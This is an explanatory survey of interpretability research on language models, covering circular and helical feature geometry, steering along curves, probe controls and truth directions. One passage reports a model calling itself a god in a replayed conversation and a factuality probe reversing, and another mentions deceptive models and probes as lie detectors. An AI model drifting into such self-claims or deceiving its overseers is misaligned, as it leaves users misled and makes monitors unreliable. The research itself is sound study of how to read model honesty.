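Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which keeps all neighbouring days together. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though they are adjacent. A single direction therefore represents the days poorly, but the Jacobian lens gives every word its own direction, and most of the other methods described so far also look for one direction per concept.

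### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They started from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder that has to rebuild a circle from very few vectors at a time tends to learn many vectors that point to different parts of it and have high cosines with one another. They therefore grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the planes in which the results varied most. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

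Two unrelated concepts could also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for a single two-dimensional feature. A candidate fails if some rotation makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it splits into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog would if each had its own direction. A circle passes both conditions. Its coordinates are dependent under any rotation, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score based on this test. The search found few other shapes that the researchers could interpret, and they could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

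Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends only on the interval between them. When similarity depends only on distance around a cycle, the vectors vary most along a cosine and a sine of the position, which together form a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove this for simple word vectors and find the predicted shapes in large language models too. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear near each month.

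To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give.

They then edited the activation at the name of the day, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

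### Wednesday plus five days

Let Monday be at angle zero and each later day one seventh of a turn further on. Wednesday is then at two sevenths of a turn, and adding five days means turning by another five sevenths. Together they make a full turn, which leads back to Monday. A network has coordinates rather than angles, and the coordinates of a sum of angles are

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

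sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

| | Turn | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 2/7 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Five days | 5/7 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Result of the two formulas | 7/7 | (1, 0), which is Monday |
| Sum of the two vectors | | (−0.45, 0), halfway between Thursday and Friday |

The formulas multiply a coordinate of the day by a coordinate of the number of days, which no weighted sum can do. The argument that ruled out a linear formula for XOR also applies here. If the output were a weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant, the vectors for "Monday plus 0" and "Wednesday plus 5" would have the same total as those for "Monday plus 5" and "Wednesday plus 0". But the first pair gives Monday twice, for a total of (2, 0), while the second gives Saturday and Wednesday, for a total of (−0.45, 0).

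An MLP layer can approximate the products because *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4. The sum and difference are linear in *x* and *y*, and squaring is a function of a single number, which several neurons can approximate using *g*.

### Adding numbers on several dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number *a* largely through nine values. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, depends only on the last digit. A fitted matrix turns the nine values into an activation. The paper calls the shape a generalised helix, since a circle combined with a line gives a spiral.

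The dials complement each other. On the dial with period 100, 27 and 28 are 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. On the dial with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, but 27 and 37 fall on the same point. To add 27 and 58, the model can turn the period-10 dial by seven tenths of a turn and then eight tenths, which ends at the digit 5. It can also turn the period-100 dial by 27 hundredths of a turn and then 58 hundredths, which ends at 85.

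In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers, which can approximate products, then combine them into the code for the sum, mostly in layers 14 to 18. Later MLP layers turn this code into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. Pasting the full activation for the right first number, *a*, into a run with a wrong one raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Pasting in only the part described by the helix's nine values raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The nine directions did better than the helix on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so the activations probably contain more structure than the helix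 describes.

Models can also use these dials to answer calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 with general-purpose number dials, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10 but not 12, and then maps 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle that it could rotate instead. In the same way, Wednesday plus five days would be 3 + 5 = 8, which maps to Monday. The edits by Engels and colleagues show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not how they do the addition.

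It is also unclear how much of the circle ordinary text uses. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and compared the activations of all seven days after the same words. The preceding words mostly shifted all seven by the same vector. With this shift removed, the days fell into seven clusters with a spread of 0.23 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring corners of a regular heptagon inscribed in the circle are 0.87 radii apart. In natural text, the days therefore seem to form seven points in a circular order, with little between them.

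### Curves for counting and for estimates

A linear probe can be very accurate even when the model represents a quantity along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. If the width is 50 characters and the line already has 42, "tin" fits and "aluminum" does not. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to keep a running count of the characters in the line. A linear probe after layer 1 accounted for 98.5% of the variation in this count, even though the model represents it along a curve rather than a single direction.

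Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe can succeed on such a curve as long as the count rises fairly steadily along some direction. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between a straight line of limited length, on which counts of 42 and 43 would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would waste space.

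Removing the six-dimensional subspace damaged the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within the subspace changed where the model broke the line. The model compares the curve for the current count with the curve for the line width, using attention heads that rotate one curve so that it best matches the other when a particular number of characters remain. Much of the computation on the curve serves to make the last step linear. In that step, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum and a threshold can decide whether the word fits.

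Estimates of uncertain quantities can form curves too. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched that distribution. This is an implicit estimate, which they call a belief. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Linear probes distinguished the nine means tested with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe that separates 300 from 350 gets steadily worse at separating neighbouring means further along, so the direction that represents the mean changes along the curve.

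### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, so the activation leaves the curve between the two end points. On the weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday (1, 0) and Thursday (−0.90, 0.43) is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where no day lies. When Sarfati and colleagues steered a model's predictions in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, they reached a mean of 500 but spread far too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the original.

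But the model can also produce such wide predictions on its own. When the mean of the numbers in the list jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A state off the curve for well-settled estimates may therefore be the model's normal response to conflicting evidence.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested steering more widely, with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line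 distances between activations correlated less well with the distances between answers, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

Steering along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and around the midpoint it sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any day. Both paths end at the same activation, so either one works for turning Monday into Thursday. The curve matters when the goal is an intermediate value, or when a researcher doesn't know how far to steer.

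Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that this kind of steering needs labelled examples of every value and an order known in advance. Their method learns from the activations how to measure distances, without using averages for labelled classes. It reached the intended answer on all four kinds of question, but it gave more natural intermediate answers than other methods only where there were few possible answers. Nobody has yet shown curves like these for concepts such as honesty, which have no obvious order to test.

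### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A probe vector has fixed weights, so it helps only if the same direction keeps the same meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for a direction meant to show whether an answer is factual. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each with both answers, and fitted a linear probe to the activation at "Yes" or "No". The probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers on new questions with no earlier conversation.

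The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few turns, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Similarly, in the Othello network, the direction representing a disc's colour reversed depending on whose turn it was. A probe trained only on ordinary questions can't distinguish true answers from the answers expected in the conversation.

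Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to ignore the opposite-day instruction. They then replayed conversations in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness, or talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same on general science questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The model's own answers changed in the same way. It got 99% of the general questions right at the start and 95% after either conversation, but its accuracy on the questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

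A script from another model had effects similar to those of the model's own conversations, while science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction changed the readings much less. In a script where two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to whichever role the model is playing. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

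These results have two possible explanations. The model may represent factuality along a different direction after such a conversation, so the old probe measures the wrong thing. Or the direction may have meant something like "true according to the current speaker" all along, and only its value changed. The formal definition of linear representation allows the second explanation, since a feature can be any function of the whole text. Results from a fixed probe can't distinguish these explanations, and either way the probe's label is unreliable in long conversations. Steering has a similar problem, because the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and measured factuality after the answer, so they could not directly test whether the model uses the direction they found.

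### What is left of the linear hypothesis

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a plane. Their revised version of superposition keeps the sum but lets each term be a small vector instead of one number:

activation = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + … + *V*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *f*ᵢ might be the two coordinates of a weekday, and *V*ᵢ a two-column matrix that maps them into activation space. If *V*ᵢ has only one column, it is an ordinary representation vector. The subspaces for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

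The claim that a concept lies in a subspace could become trivial, since any set of points lies in some subspace. It is informative only if the subspace has far fewer dimensions than that many points could span, as with the 150 character counts in six dimensions. Linear probes still work to a degree on the circle of days. Along Wednesday's direction, Wednesday has a value of 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. But 0.62 is far too large an error for linear accessibility, which requires the other days to have values close to 0.

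Lewis Smith raises a more general objection in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions (the weak claim), but questions whether everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions (the strong claim). Researchers have found many directions, but this does little to support the strong claim, because they were looking for directions.

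His main argument, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a search through thousands of positions favoured it. The program as a whole "knows" that the move is better, but no internal variable needs to contain the reason. Similarly, a model that looked up an explicit representation of the rule for the knight's move would still need some mechanism for applying it. The explanation eventually has to end in circuits that behave correctly without looking up a rule. Smith's other example is a feature for Arabic text, which shows that the model has recognised Arabic but not how it did so.

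One commenter doubted that any experiment could show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of independent directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and he gave the circles as an example. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

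Giving up linearity altogether can undermine a common way of testing whether a network follows a certain algorithm, which is to find where the network stores the algorithm's variables. Researchers use an alignment map to re-express an activation in new coordinates, replace the coordinates for one variable with those from another input, convert back, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most restrict the map to linear functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm.

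One assumption is that different inputs give different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, as a lookup table would. Another is that suitable activations can make the later layers produce any output, so the map can choose whichever activation leads to the output that the algorithm requires. The map, rather than the network, then computes the algorithm's output.

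Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, using a task where the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Their nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for the task, although a random network can't solve the task. In the Pythia models, the map needed to reach perfect agreement became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity may carry some information. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

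The circle and the helix are more flexible than a single direction but less so than an unrestricted map. Both are nonlinear functions of the day or number, but they have few adjustable parameters, and their shape follows from the order of the days or numbers. To check this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to numbers in a random order. Pasting the result into the model had no effect on its answers. An unrestricted map could also have fitted the shuffled numbers.

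## When readable information counts as knowledge

Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can make a random network appear to follow any algorithm. A flexible enough probe causes a similar problem for claims about knowledge, because it can report a fact that the model never worked out. Consider the activation at the full stop of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A researcher could make four different claims about it:

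- The activation contains the information that the sentence is false, so some procedure could recover it.
- A linear probe can read that information.
- The model uses the information to produce its output.
- The model holds the sentence to be false.

A single linear probe may read information that the model never uses. It may also read poorly some information that the model does use, such as a weekday's position on a circle. Even when a classifier can tell from an activation whether a sentence is true, the activation may not encode the sentence's truth. Whether Chicago is in Canada depends on geography as well as on the words, so a classifier with its own geographic information could label the sentence false from an activation that encoded only "Chicago" and "Canada".

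### Testing the probe with random labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score reflects both the activations and what the probe itself has learned. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example, and "quickly" always as a noun. No language model represents these labels, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the accuracy on real and random labels the probe's selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

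| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 points on the real task mean little, since it can memorise almost any labelling. The control can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply reflect that the word is easier to identify from that layer.

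*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. Earlier work gives reasons for caution. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels, because each label depends only on the word, and activations do contain the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot therefore scores badly, and no separate control is needed.

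A control should also preserve any shortcut a probe could use, so that the probe can't beat it with the shortcut alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether pasting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will rescue the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning rescue the answer more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. The paper therefore compares its probes with a control that shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random activation that rescues the answer scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 of its main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

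### Removing what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it and watching what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context on both sides. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time.

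| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical role | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
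| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A linear probe finds the starts of phrases far more often than guessing would, yet removing this information did no harm. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer and no longer need it. The row for grammatical role shows why the random control matters, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys almost everything. Probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the damage caused by removal.

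Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the intended property. They supplied the correct label as an extra input and retrained the last step. This fully restored word prediction for the 12 parts of speech, but for grammatical role word prediction reached only 74%, so they had removed other information too.

Many later studies removed only the direction of a single probe. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is weak evidence about whether the model needs the information. Suppose an activation stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read *y* perfectly. Although *y* is still there, the model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate, and nothing changes if they use the second.

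Real networks behaved the same way. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. When Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang also repeated the removal until linear probes failed, as Elazar and colleagues had done. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. For one of these models, the single-direction test had suggested that the model hardly needed the information. Even the full procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so a model might still have the information in nonlinear form.

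### What the training loss reacts to

The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use it to study concepts without removing anything. For each activation they compute the gradient of the loss, a vector that shows how a small change to each entry would affect the prediction. They then ask how much of the gradient lies in the subspace that a probe for some concept uses:

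share = sum of the squared lengths of the gradients' projections onto the subspace ÷ sum of the gradients' squared lengths

A random subspace with *k* of the *d* dimensions would get a share of about *k*/*d*. Wang and colleagues divide the real share by this expected share and take the base-2 logarithm as the score. With 15 of 1,024 dimensions, the expected share is 1.5%, so a share of 11.7% is eight times as large and scores 3. They then subtract the score of a probe trained on Hewitt and Liang's random labels and call the result Concept Energy.

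One study followed 12 concepts, such as part of speech and type of name, through 19 stages of training in two Pythia models. For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, Concept Energy reached its first peak before the probe's selectivity rose fastest. But this order depends on which point in the growth of Concept Energy is used. The point at which half the total had accumulated came before the fastest rise in selectivity for only 4 concepts.

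Early in training, the models' predictions moved towards plain word frequencies, came closest after 128 or 256 steps, and then moved away again. Word frequency stayed easy to read from the activations long after the predictions had stopped resembling it. Being easy to read therefore doesn't show that a model uses a concept. High Concept Energy doesn't show this either, and Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence of use. It describes the effect of tiny changes averaged over many texts, whereas removing a concept tests whether the model can do without it.

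Researchers often use the word "knowledge" before anyone has run such tests. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes on OLMo models for six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. The probe vectors had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. This suggests that moral concepts share something, although cosines between probe vectors depend on the choice of coordinates. Each probe had 64 training examples in 2,048 dimensions, where a plane can separate almost any 64 points however they are labeled, so only the 8 pairs of test sentences per theme can show whether a probe generalizes. The robustness test added noise to saved activations and checked only the probe, so it doesn't show what the model does with these directions.

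### Four criteria for belief

A model can use information without believing it. For example, it could predict text using how much a sentence sounds like something people say, without representing whether the sentence is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards prediction. They point out that evolution rewards reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least sometimes.

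Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because beliefs should help to explain its success. Researchers can only test this with settled facts, so it is hard to tell whether the readings track truth or a property that coincides with it on those facts, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on simple statements without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

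A reading is coherent if the probabilities it gives to related sentences fit together. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. Its probabilities should also be consistent for sentences joined by "and" or "or", and should stay the same when only the wording changes. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even should add up to 1, though nobody knows which it is. But a coherent reading may still be about something other than truth, such as what is true in the world of a novel, which obeys the same logic.

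A representation is uniform only if the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. If truth had one direction for cities and the opposite one for plants, a researcher would have to know the subject before interpreting any reading. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion partly serves researchers, who want to read a model's beliefs about questions nobody has answered yet. With a better theory of where a model stores which beliefs, researchers could also use representations that aren't uniform.

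The last criterion, use, requires the representation to affect the model's output in the way a belief should. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If we shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should give worse advice. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, where changing "plural" to "singular" should turn "are" into "is". A deceptive model also benefits from true beliefs, so the same belief can lead to opposite outputs.

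They leave open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time. This matters in practice because readings reversed during the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what humans think. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) by using coherence alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

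1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it with "Yes" and one that answers it with "No".
2. Save the activation for each. Subtract the average over all "Yes" statements from the first and the average over all "No" statements from the second, so that the probe can't just detect the word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, making (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)² as small as possible.

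The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The probe is trained without labels, and it can't determine by itself which answers are true and which are false, because swapping the two gives the same score.

Farquhar and colleagues objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many properties besides truth satisfy these conditions. For example, a probe that gives (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) = (1, 0) when the question mentions an animal and (0, 1) when it doesn't has a perfect score of zero, whatever the right answer is. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the question. Such a probe reads a combination of the property and the answer "Yes", much like the XORs that linear probes can read from real models. When Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with one of two random words,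 the unsupervised methods could sort prompts by that word.

According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the weakness arises because the method finds the most prominent difference between the paired statements. Subtracting the averages removes the difference in wording, which is the most prominent, but the next most prominent difference isn't necessarily knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly conclude that coherence alone can't identify belief.

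### What labelled truth directions show

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to human labels but made the test sentences as unambiguous as possible. They used statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including versions with "not", "and" or "or". They first looked for where LLaMA-2-13B computes whether a statement is true. They gave it two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced activations with those from the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or just before the model's answer changed the answer. They then looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement, because activations there can depend on the whole sentence.

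Because truth may be hard to separate from what sounds likely, Marks and Tegmark included negated statements, where the two diverge. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these sets, so truth probes must also detect something other than likelihood. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

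They then shifted activations along the directions they had found and measured how far the model's answer followed. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. The directions came from the training texts in the first column, and the test statements were all about Spanish words:

| Training texts | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
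|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. They could still steer the model so differently because the difference of averages estimates a representation vector, while logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, estimates a probe vector. Marks and Tegmark show that, under idealised conditions, multiplying the difference of averages by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix gives the logistic regression direction.

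The last row is a problem for the causal evidence, because a direction extracted from text with no facts in it, only likely or unlikely endings, also changed the answers substantially. On the Spanish statements without "not", truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so this test can't separate their effects. Marks and Tegmark say they don't fully understand the result. They also can't distinguish truth from common belief, since their statements are uncontroversial.

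### Whether truth directions carry over

In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements lay in opposite directions, while in the 70B model it lay in the same direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested how this depends on the model. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and applied them to the negated versions. The probes worked on no topic for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. The choice of probe hardly mattered for the better models.

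Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures with "not" more to the model than to the probe. Either way, the weaker models fail the coherence test. The pass mark was also low, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. A probe that ranks a true statement above a false one 55% of the time would have passed, but it would be useless as a lie detector.

Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes alone did not produce the separation. Probes trained on single statements also generalized to statements joined by "and" and to statements joined by "or", though less well on half the topics for "or". Bao and colleagues report that the probes generalized to question answering too, and propose using them to filter out answers that are probably wrong.

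Lampinen and colleagues used conversations as a stricter test, and even their retrained probe failed on the topic under discussion. Two directions called "truth" may not measure the same thing. Lee and colleagues point out a similar problem with "gender", which means the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and assumptions about nurses in another. The evidence supports the claim that larger models have a direction that tracks the truth of plain factual statements, but it doesn't yet show that one direction tracks what a model believes across subjects and situations.

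### Facts a model recognises but does not state

If a probe can read truth, it might also find facts that the model leaves out of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps could already recover a country's true capital when the prompt had led GPT-J to repeat a false one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) measured this for ordinary questions, without misleading prompts. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two acceptable wordings of the answer and five wrong answers make ten pairs. If the scoring method gives the correct answer the higher score in eight of them, the model's knowledge of the question is 0.8.

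One way to measure what a model knows is to score possible answers to a question and check whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones. The scores can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to the words of each answer, or internal, from a classifier trained on its activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal measure exceeds the external one. In three open models, the internal measure was on average 40% higher in relative terms. In some cases the internal scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

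This looks like the difference between recognising a name on a list and recalling it. The classifier was trained on different questions, so it could hardly have memorised these answers, and most of the extra accuracy must come from the model. But the classifier could recognise the correct answer only after someone had written it down. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, such a fact may be accurate and readable, but the model doesn't use it, at least to answer this question.

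### Reading whether a number is prime

A thought experiment shows how much of the computation a probe can do itself. Suppose a language model's activation holds a 20-digit number, with ten directions for each digit, 200 in all. A linear probe can read the last digit by finding which of that digit's ten directions is active. A researcher then trains a large network on many such activations, and it learns to classify correctly whether the number is prime. Does the language model know that the number is prime?

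The activation determines the answer, since each set of digits has only one correct answer. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that an expressive enough probe can learn any task if the representation loses no information. But the calculation is long. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard method, can establish whether any 20-digit number is prime by checking it against twelve fixed primes, which takes about 800 squarings of numbers up to 20 digits long, each followed by a division. If the reader does all that, the model has supplied only the digits.

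High accuracy alone wouldn't even show that the probe had calculated whether a number is prime. Only about 2.2% of 20-digit numbers are prime, so always answering "not prime" is right 98% of the time. Even on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, a linear probe could reach about 81% by answering "prime" whenever the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. That rule is right for every prime and for about 61% of the non-primes.

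Random labels would not reveal the problem either. In Hewitt and Liang's control, a probe does well by memorising a label for each word, which helps only if the same words appear in the test. Here the test numbers are all new, so the reader would do no better than chance on random labels and would look highly selective, even though it does the calculation itself. A better comparison is to train the same reader directly on the digits, without a language model. If it does just as well, the model has contributed nothing. If a much smaller reader is enough when trained on the model's activations, the model has done part of the calculation.

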